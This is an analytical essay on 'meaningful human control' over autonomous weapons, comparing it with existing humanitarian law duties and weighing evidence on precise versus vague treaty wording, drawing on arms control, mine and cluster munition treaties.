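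The requirement could also rest on ethical objections to weapons that the law permits. The ICRC (2022), in a journal reprint of its May 2021 position, recommended prohibiting unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricting all others. It based the prohibition on targeting people partly on ethics. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026) again listed ethical concerns separately from legal and humanitarian ones, and concluded that existing law "does not provide all the answers".

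The December 2025 paper leaves ethics out of its analysis and makes a fairly strong case against using autonomous weapons against people on legal grounds alone. For example, the ICRC notes that some states treat a white flag as a sign of surrender and others as an offer to negotiate. A machine that matches sensor readings to a general profile is unlikely to interpret such signs reliably. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which such use would not create a significant risk of violations.

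But even if the weapon carries a significant risk of illegality in realistic situations, it might still be able to attack people lawfully in unusual ones, and a complete prohibition would cover those too. Supporters need either an ethical argument for prohibiting the weapon in those cases or a practical one, such as the advantage of a simple rule that armed forces can't stretch. Of the three functions that Amoroso and Tamburrini give the human, only preventing unlawful attacks depends on how well the weapon follows the existing rules.

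Kakko also argues that accuracy cannot be the only consideration. If a person and a machine each made the right choice 99 times out of 100, accuracy would give no reason to prefer the person. But someone must still answer for the remaining mistake, and a machine cannot. For Kakko, control is meaningful only if it leaves a person morally and legally liable. Someone who only presses "yes" when prompted may not be liable.

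Kakko supports this with a Finnish case. Finland's tax administration made about 120,000 decisions a year without any official taking part. A deputy ombudsman found this unconstitutional, partly because Finnish law requires each decision to carry the name and contact details of a responsible person. The officials who answered enquiries had played no part in the decisions and did not know the details.

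The case shows that a legal system can require a human decision-maker for reasons other than accuracy, and can do so quite precisely. However, the ombudsman was applying Finnish law, and humanitarian law has no similar rule requiring that the person who approved a strike be named. Kakko's argument is therefore better as a reason to adopt such a rule than as evidence that armed forces must already follow one.

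Some writers believe that no new treaty is necessary because meaningful human control is already customary international law. Such law comes from a general practice that states follow because they consider it legally binding. Crootof reports that some drew this conclusion from the lack of opposition to the principle, but she points out that states had not agreed on what it requires. Chengeta (2017) still called it an "emerging notion" in *Defining the Emerging Notion of "Meaningful Human Control" in Weapon Systems*. The United States and Russia now openly reject the phrase, so the claim that it is already customary law looks weak.

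A requirement can go beyond existing law without being vague. In August 2026, the ICRC proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. A tester could check most of these criteria with a mannequin and a heat source. The ICRC's proposed limits on duration and area are less definite because they contain no figures. The critics' claim that nobody has explained how far the requirement goes is therefore fair for those limits, but not for the prohibition on targeting people.

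### Can an attack pass one test and fail the other?

The requirement of meaningful human control differs from existing humanitarian law, at least if "control" includes the power to intervene. On that reading, an attack can be lawful without meeting the requirement, and it can meet the requirement and still be unlawful.

Suppose the search munition without an abort link is launched into a desert that soldiers have closed to civilians. If it can't leave the area and its target profile matches nothing there except enemy radars, a legal adviser could approve the attack on Schmitt's reasoning. The attack would still fail any requirement that a person be able to stop the weapon.

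Suppose an operator watches the original munition on live video as it approaches a radar beside a crowded market. The battle is nearly over, and destroying the radar would bring little advantage. The operator knows all this, has two minutes to abort, and lets the strike continue. The operator has full control over whether the strike happens, but the attack is unlawful because the expected civilian harm is excessive.

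An example of a lawful attack is harder to find when the operator presses the button by reflex. Suppose an operator approves a strike without looking at the screen, and the munition happens to destroy an isolated radar. No civilian is hurt, but the operator may still have broken the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target.

The law judges attackers by what they could reasonably expect beforehand. Schmitt gives the example of an attacker who reasonably expects five civilian deaths and causes fifteen. If five deaths were not excessive, the higher number does not make the attack disproportionate. By the same reasoning, a harmless result doesn't excuse an attacker who failed to check.

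"Meaningful" most clearly excludes control in name only, which is often unlawful already. The requirement adds more when it means that people must be able to intervene, even in attacks that careful planning has made lawful.

### The search munition, duty by duty

The table below applies the duties in Additional Protocol I to the original search munition, which has an abort link. States that have not joined the Protocol, including the United States, are bound by the duties that are also customary law. Most of the disputes come from the ICRC's 2025 paper or Schmitt's article, but the question about choosing between similar targets is an inference from the treaty's wording.

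| Duty | Already required | Disputed or unsettled | Would be new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack only military objectives (Articles 51 and 52) | The commander ensures that any object the munition may strike will be a military objective at the time | Whether the law already confines such weapons to objectives that are military by nature | An express rule to that effect, which the munition would satisfy |
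| Avoid indiscriminate attacks (Article 51) | The commander knows what else might trigger the munition, such as an airport radar | Whether the whole search is one attack or each strike is a separate one | An express ban on weapons whose effects users cannot understand, predict and explain |
| Presume civilian use in case of doubt (Article 52) | If an object normally serves civilian purposes, the attacker presumes that it still does | Whether this presumption binds states outside the Protocol | No specific proposal |
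| Avoid excessive civilian harm (Articles 51 and 57) | The commander weighs the harm that any possible strike may cause | Whether to count the advantage of each strike alone or of the wider attack | Use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects |
| Verify the target (Article 57) | The commander does everything feasible, such as sending a drone to look first | How far the munition's own sensors can replace human checks | A person's approval of each radar |
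| Choose means that spare civilians (Article 57) | The commander compares the munition with other available weapons | Whether a weapon that allows better human intervention must take priority | General limits on duration, area and number of strikes |
| Choose the safest of several similar targets (Article 57) | The commander prefers a radar in a field to one beside flats if either gives a similar advantage | Whether this choice remains "possible" when the munition picks the radar | No specific proposal |
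| Cancel or suspend an unlawful attack (Article 57) | The operator aborts if the strike would clearly be unlawful | Whether designers must provide a link and enough information to reveal the problem | Supervision and deactivation as far as feasible, or self-destruction if not |
| Warn civilians (Article 57) | The attacker gives effective warning unless circumstances do not permit it | Whether the attacker must choose another weapon if this one makes a warning impossible | No specific proposal |

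The requirements in the first column are already demanding. If nobody has checked whether the target profile matches an airport radar inside the search area, the launch is probably unlawful even if the operator has an excellent abort link. Existing law also gives the commander good reasons to shorten the search or close a road, though it sets no standard limit in minutes or square kilometres.

Some of the disputes could change the result. Suppose the commander expects two civilian deaths if the munition strikes one radar. Destroying that radar alone would bring a small advantage, but destroying it together with four others would open a route for aircraft. The ICRC allows the commander to consider the wider advantage if the radars belong to a single air-defence system and the strikes form part of one coordinated attack. Otherwise the commander must justify each strike separately. Better control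 over the munition wouldn't settle whether to weigh the deaths against the small advantage or the wider one.

An autonomous munition can also make it harder to meet the duty to choose the safest target. If two radars would bring a similar advantage and the munition attacks whichever it finds first, the commander has given up the choice between them. The commander could get it back by redrawing the search area or using a guided missile. The ICRC holds that using an autonomous weapon cannot justify omitting precautions that another weapon would have made feasible. If that is right, the munition's inability to choose the safer radar is a reason to use another weapon.

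The duty to cancel an attack comes closest to requiring control while a weapon searches for a target, but it does not clearly require an abort link on every weapon. The ICRC argues that designers must let users monitor the weapon and intervene in time, or include self-destruction or a similar mechanism. A critic could answer that the duty only requires what is feasible in the circumstances, and that operators cannot call back many weapons already in service. The ICRC has a stronger, narrower argument that when two suitable weapons are available and intervention would reduce civilian harm, the rules on precautions may require the attacker to choose the one that allows it.

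### Which reading escapes the dilemma?

Meaningful human control is most defensible when read as a heading for specific conditions that let people perform their existing duties when a weapon finds its own targets. For the search munition, these might include a tested target profile, a bounded search, a commander who knows what is in the area, and either a working abort link or a self-destruct mechanism. Read this way, the requirement would add to existing law by settling matters that states now dispute. States would also know what they have to do, provided that drafters write the conditions into the text.

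The drawback is that supporters can no longer present the requirement as a simple reminder of existing law. States would have to accept one interpretation of disputed duties, and some would lose freedom they believe they have. The phrase "meaningful human control" would also add little, because a government could agree to every condition under the American heading of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the munition's designers would have the same job.

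This reading also wouldn't satisfy everyone who wants the phrase in a treaty. It could permit the munition without an abort link in the closed desert, since planning and self-destruction would limit the effects there. People who think a machine should never complete an attack that humans can no longer call off would need an additional rule. So would those who want to prohibit weapons that target people, even where the law would allow the attack. States can write both rules in plain language, but the rules would limit attacks that may endanger no civilians, and some armed forces will find that unacceptable.

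## Judging whether more precise wording improves compliance

People who call "meaningful human control" too vague usually assume that states obey precise obligations better than imprecise ones. If so, a treaty that limited the search munition to 30 minutes of searching would restrain governments more than one that required meaningful control. Some evidence supports this assumption, but the best of it concerns human rights commissions rather than weapons. The record of arms control suggests that an exact limit achieves much less when governments can't check whether others are keeping to it.

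### Why precision should help

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes international agreements by three features that can vary separately. Obligation is how far a commitment legally binds a state. Precision is how unambiguously the rules define what a state must, may or may not do. Delegation is how far states let courts or other third parties interpret and apply the rules. The US–Soviet arms control treaties rate high on obligation and precision but low on delegation. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was binding, but most of its commitments were general and no independent body interpreted them. A treaty that required "meaningful human control" without further detail would resemble the Vienna Convention.

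Vague rules can work well when someone has the authority to interpret them. American law forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade", and courts have gradually worked out which business deals that covers. There is usually no such court between states, so the government whose conduct is in question interprets the rule itself. Abbott and colleagues consider precision especially important in international law because it leaves less room for self-serving readings. They cite the legal scholar Thomas Franck, who called clear rules "determinate" and argued that clarity makes a rule more legitimate and so strengthens its "compliance pull".

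But a precise rule can be weak, as China's proposal showed. In an example that Abbott and colleagues credit to the philosopher Frederick Schauer, drivers who normally travel at 50 miles an hour might slow to 40 if told to drive slowly, while a limit of 55 would not slow them. Similarly, a treaty that let munitions search up to 500 square kilometres would be clear, but the search munition, which covers 100, would already comply. A cautious commander required to keep "meaningful" control might choose a smaller area.

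### Breaking a rule without bad faith

Nobody knows how often states comply with treaties in general. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, ask how one would weigh Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against its unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. They assume that states mostly intend to keep their agreements, and look for reasons why states break them anyway. One reason is ambiguity, meaning wording that leaves some conduct neither clearly permitted nor clearly forbidden. Two governments can disagree in good faith about whether such conduct breaks the treaty.

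The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 confined certain large radars to "the periphery of the national territory". The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from its border. Whether they were on the periphery was debatable, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built another at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Chayes and Chayes regard Krasnoyarsk as the only indisputable Soviet arms control violation of that period. Some observers thought American silence about the earlier radars had encouraged it. The case supports critics of vague wording, because a limit of 100 kilometres would have made the earlier radars a clear breach and given the United States a reason to complain sooner.

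More precise wording also settled an argument about American conduct. A 1972 agreement prohibited deliberate concealment that hindered the other side's satellites, but the United States covered missile silos with opaque shelters while modifying them. The next treaty expressly prohibited such shelters.

But detail creates its own problems. A lawyer can argue that whatever a long list omits must be allowed, and Chayes and Chayes compare the result to the American tax code. Even a plain prohibition can leave doubt about what it covers. World trade rules forbade import quotas, so lawyers in the Nixon administration arranged for Japanese steelmakers to limit their sales to the United States voluntarily. The government had imposed no quota, though the steelmakers might well have expected one if they refused.

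A general text can also lead to a precise one. Two years after the Vienna Convention, a framework treaty, the Montreal Protocol required states to halve their consumption of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to stop using them by that date. The CCW is also a framework treaty and could develop similarly. But governments agreed on the Montreal figures after scientists had established what the chemicals were doing to the ozone layer, and a comparable measurement is unlikely to establish how long a munition should be allowed to search.

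### Do precise treaties attract states that already comply?

States choose which treaties to join and how to word them, so a good record under a precise treaty proves little. Suppose that 100 states own search munitions and 50 of them already fit a reliable abort link. A treaty that requires the link in exact terms attracts only those 50. All of them comply, and the treaty has not changed a single munition. A looser treaty attracts all 100 states and persuades 20 of the others to add the link. Its compliance rate is only 70 per cent, but it has changed the weapons of 20 states. (The figures are invented.)

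In *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, Linos and Pegram (2016) chose to study the Paris Principles of 1991 because governments had little chance to weaken them. The Principles recommend how countries should design national human rights institutions, agencies that typically hear complaints and advise on legislation. About 50 people met in Paris for three days, few of them on behalf of governments. Four participants drafted the text privately, and the meeting adopted it without debate. The UN General Assembly endorsed it unchanged in 1993.

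The study covers 22 safeguards in the institutions of 107 countries. The Principles recommend eight of the safeguards firmly and nine flexibly (in vague, optional or conditional terms), and do not mention the other five. The firm recommendations were apparently no easier to follow, since experts rated both groups of safeguards as almost equally difficult, and institutions founded before the Paris meeting had included them about equally often.

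After the meeting, the wording made a large difference:

| Estimated probability that a new institution has a safeguard | Not mentioned | Firmly recommended |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Democracies | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Authoritarian states | 0.42 | 0.81 |

Flexible wording had no detectable effect compared with leaving a safeguard out, and it may even have done harm. Among authoritarian states, the probability that an institution had a flexibly worded safeguard was 0.64 for institutions founded before the meeting and 0.44 for those founded after it. According to a summary on the politics website Good Authority, these governments exploited the flexible wording to cut back on safeguards they would otherwise have created. This is plausible, but the older and newer institutions belong to different countries, and Linos and Pegram call the comparison tentative.

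This is the critics' best evidence, and it suggests a danger for a treaty on autonomous weapons. If the treaty set precise requirements for the abort link but vague ones for the operator's information, a reluctant government might perfect the link and spend nothing on the screen the operator needs to judge when to use it.

The study has limits as a guide to "meaningful human control", though. The Principles mostly use "shall" for firm recommendations and "may" for flexible ones, so governments may have ignored the flexible ones because they were optional rather than vague. A treaty could be both vague and compulsory if it said that states "shall" ensure meaningful human control. One of the firmly recommended safeguards, a "broad" human rights mandate, was itself imprecise. The study also measured what governments wrote into their institutions' charters, which anyone can read, whereas few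 outsiders will inspect a munition's software.

### Evidence from wars, borders and surveys

James Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) offers less direct evidence. It compared how states treated each other in twentieth-century interstate wars, separately for subjects such as prisoners, civilians and chemical weapons. Each side tended to treat the other as it was treated, especially when both had ratified the relevant treaty. States complied much better with the rules on chemical and biological weapons than with those on the treatment of civilians. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of wording, because the ban on gas is not only simpler but also easier to enforce. Commanders can control a stock of gas shells more easily than the conduct of every soldier, and the enemy soon notices a gas attack.

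In a 2011 study of territorial disputes since 1945, Paul Huth, Sarah Croco and Benjamin Appel found that a clear legal advantage for one side made a peaceful settlement more likely. Clear law can apparently give rivals a point to agree on. But Huth, Croco and Appel measured clarity by the relative strength of the two sides' claims, which depends on old treaties and maps as well as on how precisely the rules were drafted.

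In survey experiments published in 2009, Yuval Feldman and Doron Teichman asked people about breaking the law when a penalty was uncertain. Participants were more willing to break it when the uncertainty came from an imprecise law than when it came from patchy enforcement of a clear one. This suggests that people give themselves the benefit of the doubt, which is what critics expect governments to do with "meaningful". But the participants were answering hypothetical questions for themselves, so the result may not apply to a defence ministry, which has lawyers, rivals and a procurement budget.

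### When exact wording misses a new weapon

Canfil (2026), in *Convergent Flexibility*, argues that trying to remove ambiguity from a treaty can make it harder to apply to new technology. The argument depends on distinguishing vague terms from general ones, which cover a wide class. For example, "vehicle" is more general than "horse-drawn carriage", and a park that banned only horse-drawn carriages in 1885 would have had no rule against the first cars.

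In the main experiment, 450 law students and lawyers, recruited through American law schools, wrote advice on how an invented treaty applied to a new satellite. Some read a specific version of the treaty and others a more general one, and the satellite either resembled earlier ones or had an unfamiliar kind of orbit. Participants with the specific text usually concluded that the treaty restricted the familiar satellite but permitted the unfamiliar one, while those with the general text tended to conclude that it restricted both. Their conclusions differed little between those advising a neutral registration office and those advising a government that badly wanted to launch.

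The result concerns legal advice, which a government can ignore. Prizes for persuasive writing may also have encouraged participants to choose positions that were easy to defend. Still, the experiment gives a reason not to define autonomous weapons by a list of current models. A rule about "any weapon that selects and attacks targets after activation" would cover designs nobody has thought of yet. But the experiment doesn't justify using "meaningful", because that word is vague, and Canfil expects vague terms to produce conflicting interpretations.

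### Exact missile ranges in the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 defined the weapons it banned very precisely. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The treaty even defined a cruise missile's range as the greatest distance it could fly in its standard design mode before running out of fuel. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and each had sent inspectors to watch the other do it.

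In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia answered that the missile could fly no more than 480 kilometres. Both governments accepted the 500-kilometre limit but disagreed about how far this missile could fly. A satellite can photograph a launcher but cannot measure the fuel inside a missile, and the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's launch container, which could not prove the range either.

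According to American officials, Russia had also taken advantage of an exception. The treaty let the parties test cruise missiles intended for ships or aircraft from fixed launchers on land. The officials said that Russia had flown the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then a shorter distance from a mobile one, to make the missile appear to comply.

Russia also made accusations, some of which did concern the wording. It claimed that American armed drones fitted the treaty's definition of a ground-launched cruise missile, and that launchers at a missile-defence base in Romania could fire prohibited missiles. The United States rejected both claims. The negotiators of 1987 had set precise ranges but had not provided for reusable armed aircraft.

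Because the limit was precise, inspectors knew which missiles to count, and the American charge was definite enough for NATO governments to endorse it in December 2018. But precision did not settle the facts or preserve the treaty, and the United States withdrew in August 2019.

### Banning biological weapons by purpose

By contrast, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, without listing specific agents or setting a maximum weight. A weight limit would make little sense, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from a tiny sample within days, and a vaccine manufacturer may have good reason to keep a dangerous strain.

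The Soviet Union joined the Convention and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin did not acknowledge the military cause until 1992. Vague wording does not plausibly explain this breach, since producing anthrax for weapons violates the Convention on any reading. The programme survived because the Convention provides for no routine inspections, and without them a precise limit, such as ten grams, would have been just as easy to break in a closed laboratory.

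The purpose test leaves doubt about defensive research. *The New York Times* reported in 2001 that the United States had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, which officials justified as a way of learning about the threat. Some arms control experts thought this violated the Convention. A weight limit would not have settled the dispute, which was about whether a state may build part of a weapon to defend against it.

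Defining the ban by purpose has also kept it up to date, so it covers an organism designed on a computer tomorrow as well as it covered anthrax in 1972. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 combines a similar ban with detailed lists of chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. Canfil treats novichok, a family of Russian nerve agents that were missing from those lists, as a failure of precise drafting. That seems only partly right, because although states had to amend the lists, the Convention already prohibited using novichok to poison people. It bans toxic chemicals intended for such purposes whether or not they are listed.

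### A requirement that outsiders can hardly check

| Treaty provision | Wording | Can other states see the conduct? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear tests in the atmosphere (1963) | Precise | Yes | The original parties stopped such tests |
| Radars on the "periphery" (1972) | Vague | Yes, by satellite | Doubt about the earlier radars, agreement about Krasnoyarsk |
| No ground-launched missiles of 500 to 5,500 kilometres (1987) | Precise | Only in part | An agreed limit and disputed facts |
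| No biological agents without a peaceful purpose (1972) | General, with doubtful cases | Hardly | A large secret programme and disputes about defensive research |

Four examples can't establish a pattern, and they differ in much more than wording. States may also have complied because they feared how other states would respond to cheating. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai cites research by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom that found such fear important in some US–Soviet agreements, even though these had no formal enforcement provisions. But a state can only punish a breach it detects, and detection was the main difficulty in both the INF dispute and the Soviet biological programme.

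A requirement of human control would be at least as hard to check. Foreign satellites might detect the search munition's launcher, and investigators might find the wreck of a radar, but neither would show how long the software let the munition search, what the operator saw, or whether the abort link was working. A technician could change the search limit from 30 minutes to six hours without changing how the weapon looks. Video of a strike on a civilian radar would prove that something had gone wrong, but not whether the operator was unable to intervene or chose not to.

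The American missile-defence programme of the 1980s shows what is likely to happen instead. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, on its traditional interpretation, prohibited tests of space-based "components", and Congress insisted that the Pentagon comply. The Pentagon set up a legal unit to check each proposed test against intricate internal rules. The unit approved devices that it judged incapable of working as components, usually because of limits on power or other design features that outsiders might not be able to observe. Chayes and Chayes believe that it applied the rules conscientiously. But the rules were classified, no Soviet lawyer had seen them, and the United States would probably not have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms.

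A state that reviews its own autonomous weapons would be in much the same position. Its reviewers might turn "meaningful human control" into strict limits on search time and area, but its rivals would have to rely on its word that it had done so. Writing those limits into the treaty would let every state know what the others had promised, but it wouldn't show whether they had complied.

Precise limits could still change behaviour inside governments that intend to comply. Chayes and Chayes point out that officials normally follow an established rule, and that anyone who proposes to break it openly has a lot of persuading to do. An engineer who wants to extend the search to six hours would have to justify exceeding a written limit of 30 minutes, which is harder than arguing that the control is still meaningful. Other governments would gain confidence only if the parties exchanged test records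 or admitted foreign observers to trials, and few armed forces will want to reveal how their munitions find a target.

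## Choosing between a fixed threshold and a general standard

A 30-minute limit on how long a weapon may search for targets is easier to apply than a duty of meaningful human control, but states must first agree on the figure, and the same figure must then work wherever armed forces use the weapon. Legal theorists treat this as a choice between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, specifies in advance what people must do, while a standard, such as a duty to drive safely or to maintain meaningful human control, leaves part of that to whoever judges the case.

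Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, illustrates the difference with a police officer. An officer who may ticket only drivers going faster than 55 miles an hour must determine each car's speed but does not decide which speeds are unlawful. An officer told simply to "ensure safe driving" decides that too. Schauer therefore sees rules largely as a way of allocating power. A 30-minute limit lets the negotiators decide how long a munition may search, whereas a general standard usually leaves that decision to the state that launches it.

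### Counting the cost of a rule and a standard

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) compared the effort needed to make and apply each kind of law. A rule usually takes more effort to make, because lawmakers have to decide its content in advance. A standard takes more effort to apply, because people have to work out what it requires each time they act, and so does any court that later judges them. The extra effort of making a rule is spent once, whereas the extra effort of applying a standard recurs. Rules are therefore better for conduct that is frequent and similar, and standards for conduct that is rare and varied.

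Suppose that a rule on search munitions costs 100 units of effort to agree and 1 unit per weapon review, while a standard costs 20 to agree and 5 per review. (These figures, and the others in this calculation, are invented.) After *n* reviews, the totals are:

rule: 100 + *n*

standard: 20 + 5*n*

After five reviews, the rule has cost 105 and the standard 45. After 20 reviews, both have cost 120, and from then on the rule is cheaper. After 50 reviews, the rule has cost 150 and the standard 270.

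The CCW's members could easily conduct 20 reviews between them. Commanders also have to apply the requirement before each launch, and there may be thousands of launches. The case for a rule looks strong on frequency alone.

But delegations in Geneva do the work of agreeing on a rule, while military lawyers do the work of applying a standard, and a government that reviews its weapons carelessly does hardly any. The estimate of 100 units also depends on states being able to agree on a figure at all. Under the CCW's consensus rule, they may fail to agree however much effort they make.

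### Adding the cost of mistakes

A rule will sometimes give the wrong answer, which the calculation so far has ignored. Schauer explains that a rule is a generalisation, so it fits its purpose imperfectly. It is over-inclusive if it covers cases that do no harm, and under-inclusive if it misses cases that do. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" sign keeps out a well-behaved guide dog but allows bears. A minimum driving age of 16 excludes some responsible 15-year-olds and admits some reckless adults.

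Judith Wagner DeCew notes in her review of Schauer's book on rules that he does not consider it a defect when a rule gives the wrong result in a particular case. In his account, people follow a rule only if they treat it as a reason to act even in such cases. For example, a restaurant that decided whether to admit each dog based on its behaviour would have no rule about dogs.

Schauer also observes that an official who makes an exception to a "no dogs" sign for a guide dog seems to claim less authority than one who extends the ban to bears. Under a weapons treaty, the reverse is true, and extending a limit takes less authority than making an exception. A state may always restrict its own munitions more than the treaty requires, so a conscientious government can correct an under-inclusive limit without asking anyone. But if it ignores the limit, even in a harmless case, it breaks the treaty.

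We can include mistakes in the calculation by counting each wrong decision as a loss of 30 units, whether the reviewer approves a dangerous use or forbids a harmless one.

| Situation | Rule is wrong | Standard is wrong | Total for rule | Total for standard | Rule becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 0% | 0% | 100 + *n* | 20 + 5*n* | After 20 reviews |
| Similar battlefields | 10% | 5% | 100 + 4*n* | 20 + 6.5*n* | After 32 reviews |
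| Varied battlefields | 25% | 5% | 100 + 8.5*n* | 20 + 6.5*n* | Never |

The rule saves 4 units of effort per review. That saving disappears if the rule's error rate is more than about 13 percentage points above the standard's, because 13 per cent of 30 is roughly 4.

The rule is wrong more often when battlefields vary. If the search munition could safely search for six hours in a closed desert, 30 minutes over farmland and two minutes over a town, a 30-minute limit would suit the farmland, but it would forbid five and a half harmless hours in the desert and allow 28 dangerous minutes over the town. With a two-minute limit, the munition would rarely find a radar anywhere, and a six-hour limit would protect nobody in the town.

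States could write a limit for each of three types of terrain, which would give the wrong result less often than a single limit. Kaplow points out that a law's level of detail is a separate question from when lawmakers settle its content, so a rule need not be crude. But negotiators would then have to agree on three figures and on where farmland ends and a town begins, and a square ten kilometres on a side can easily contain both.

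The 5 per cent error rate assumed for the standard is also generous, because reviewers may misjudge what "meaningful" requires and governments tend to resolve doubts in their own favour. If reviewers applying the standard were wrong 20 per cent of the time, the fixed threshold would become cheaper after 32 reviews, even on varied battlefields. The choice therefore depends less on the threshold's error rate alone than on whether that rate is much higher than the reviewers'.

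### Four candidate limits for the search munition

Negotiators could limit how long the munition searches or how large an area it covers. They could also require a person to approve each target, or guarantee the operator a minimum time to decide. The approval requirement is a rule even though it contains no number. The figures in the table are again only illustrations.

| Candidate limit | Harmless use it would forbid | Harmful use it would allow |
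|---|---|---|
| The search lasts at most 30 minutes | A two-hour search of a desert that soldiers have closed and keep under watch | A ten-minute search of a suburb at the end of the school day |
| The search covers at most 100 square kilometres | A search of 300 square kilometres of uninhabited salt flats | A search of one square kilometre that contains a radar beside a full hospital |
| A person approves each target | A launch into the closed desert while the enemy is jamming the link | A strike that an operator approves from a video image too narrow to show the flats next to the radar |
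| The operator has at least 20 seconds to decide | A strike on a radar in open country that the crew recognises at once, ten seconds before it drives into a tunnel | Eight strikes at once, for which a single operator has the same 20 seconds |

A limit on duration is the easiest for an engineer to implement because it needs only a timer. It also addresses the danger that the commander's information about the area will go out of date. But an army can launch twelve munitions one after another and search the same suburb for six hours without any of them exceeding a 30-minute limit. A drafter could limit the duration of the whole attack instead, but would then have to define "attack", which states already interpret differently.

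The area limit has a similar loophole, because several munitions can search neighbouring squares. Negotiators can't take an obvious figure from existing weapons either. *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (Jenzen-Jones, 2021) gives the search area of a submunition from the German SMArt 155 artillery shell as 35,000 square metres, and the search munition covers about 2,900 times as much. Negotiators could set a limit almost anywhere between the two, and they couldn't tell from either weapon where the danger to civilians becomes too great, because that depends mainly on how many people are in the area.

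A minimum decision time keeps the operator from having to act by reflex, but only if nothing else needs the operator's attention. If eight munitions attack at once, a 20-second minimum leaves 2.5 seconds for each strike. A further rule could cap the number of munitions per operator, but it would also fail in some cases, since eight munitions over an empty desert may need less attention than one over a village.

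A requirement that a person approve each target is different because people disagree about its purpose. If its purpose is to protect civilians, it is over-inclusive when it forbids a launch into the closed desert. But for someone who thinks a person should make every decision to use lethal force, that launch is wrong even if no civilian is within 50 kilometres, and the requirement has worked as intended. States that disagree about the purpose of human control will therefore also disagree about how often any given limit gives the wrong result.

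### The limits on mines

The CCW's rules on mines and booby-traps, *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), require every anti-personnel mine to be detectable by commonly available detectors, with a signal at least as strong as that from 8 grams of iron in a single lump.

The Protocol also limits how long anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft can remain active. No more than 10 per cent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. A back-up, such as a battery that runs down, must ensure that no more than one in a thousand of all those scattered still works as a mine after 120 days.

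Armed forces needed little engineering to meet the detectability limit. They fixed a steel washer to plastic mines such as the American M14. Self-destruction is harder to add to an old mine, but American scatterable mines already destroyed themselves within about two weeks when states agreed on a 30-day limit. For mines made before the Protocol entered into force, a government could delay meeting the self-destruction limits for up to nine years. Belarus cited this clause in a declaration in March 2004, according to the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank.

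Neither time limit measures harm directly. A scattered mine can kill a farmer on day 29, while a mine that lasts for years inside a guarded fence may hurt nobody. The drafters dealt with the second case by exempting hand-laid mines, provided that soldiers mark, fence and monitor the area and clear it before they leave.

For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the same treaty sets no figures. It requires only that, "to the extent feasible", they have an effective mechanism for self-destruction or self-neutralisation and a back-up designed to stop the mine from working once it no longer serves its military purpose. States later tried to agree on stricter requirements. The most controversial issues were detectability and "active life" (how long a mine remains dangerous), according to a coordinator's paper published by UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office. The talks ended in 2006 without a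 new protocol. States had settled both issues for anti-personnel mines ten years earlier, so a rule can evidently be much harder to agree on for one weapon than for a similar one.

### Counting and weighing submunitions

The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 bans weapons that scatter small explosive submunitions. Its Article 2(2)(c) makes an exception that is directly relevant to autonomous weapons, because it covers submunitions that use sensors to find their own targets. The weapon must meet five conditions:

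- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

A weapon that meets only four of these criteria is still a banned cluster munition, as the Cluster Munition Coalition's *What is a cluster bomb?* explains. According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Cluster munitions*, the drafters wanted to ban every cluster munition that posed a humanitarian problem, but not sensor-fuzed weapons with few submunitions and higher reliability.

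Jenzen-Jones applied the conditions to five sensor-fuzed weapons:

| Weapon | Submunitions | Weight of each | Banned by the Convention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMArt 155 (Germany) | 2 | 6–7 kg | No |
| BONUS (Sweden and France) | 2 | 6.5 kg | No |
| SADARM (United States) | 2 | 13.6 kg | No |
| RBK-500 SPBE-D (Russia) | 15 | 17.3 kg | Yes |
| CBU-105 (United States) | 40 | 3.4 kg | Yes |

All five search for individual vehicles and have self-destruction mechanisms. They differ in the number and weight of their submunitions, and drawing the line there has some odd results. The Russian bomb is banned because it holds 15 submunitions, but a Russian rocket that carries five of the same submunitions is permitted, even though three of those rockets deliver as many as the bomb. The American submunition is about 600 grams too light to be permitted. Its dispenser holds only four, and Jenzen-Jones points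 out that the dispenser would fall outside the ban if somebody made the submunition heavier and used the dispenser by itself.

He also reports that some observers consider both limits largely arbitrary, because nobody has shown that either reduces indiscriminate effects or the danger from unexploded submunitions. That is mostly fair, though limiting the number of submunitions does make each weapon less dangerous. If 1 per cent of submunitions fail to explode, a bomb with 40 of them leaves at least one on the ground about a third of the time, while a shell with two does so about 2 per cent of the time. But 20 such shells carry 40 submunitions between them and leave as many duds on average as the bomb, so the limit doesn't necessarily make the battlefield safer.

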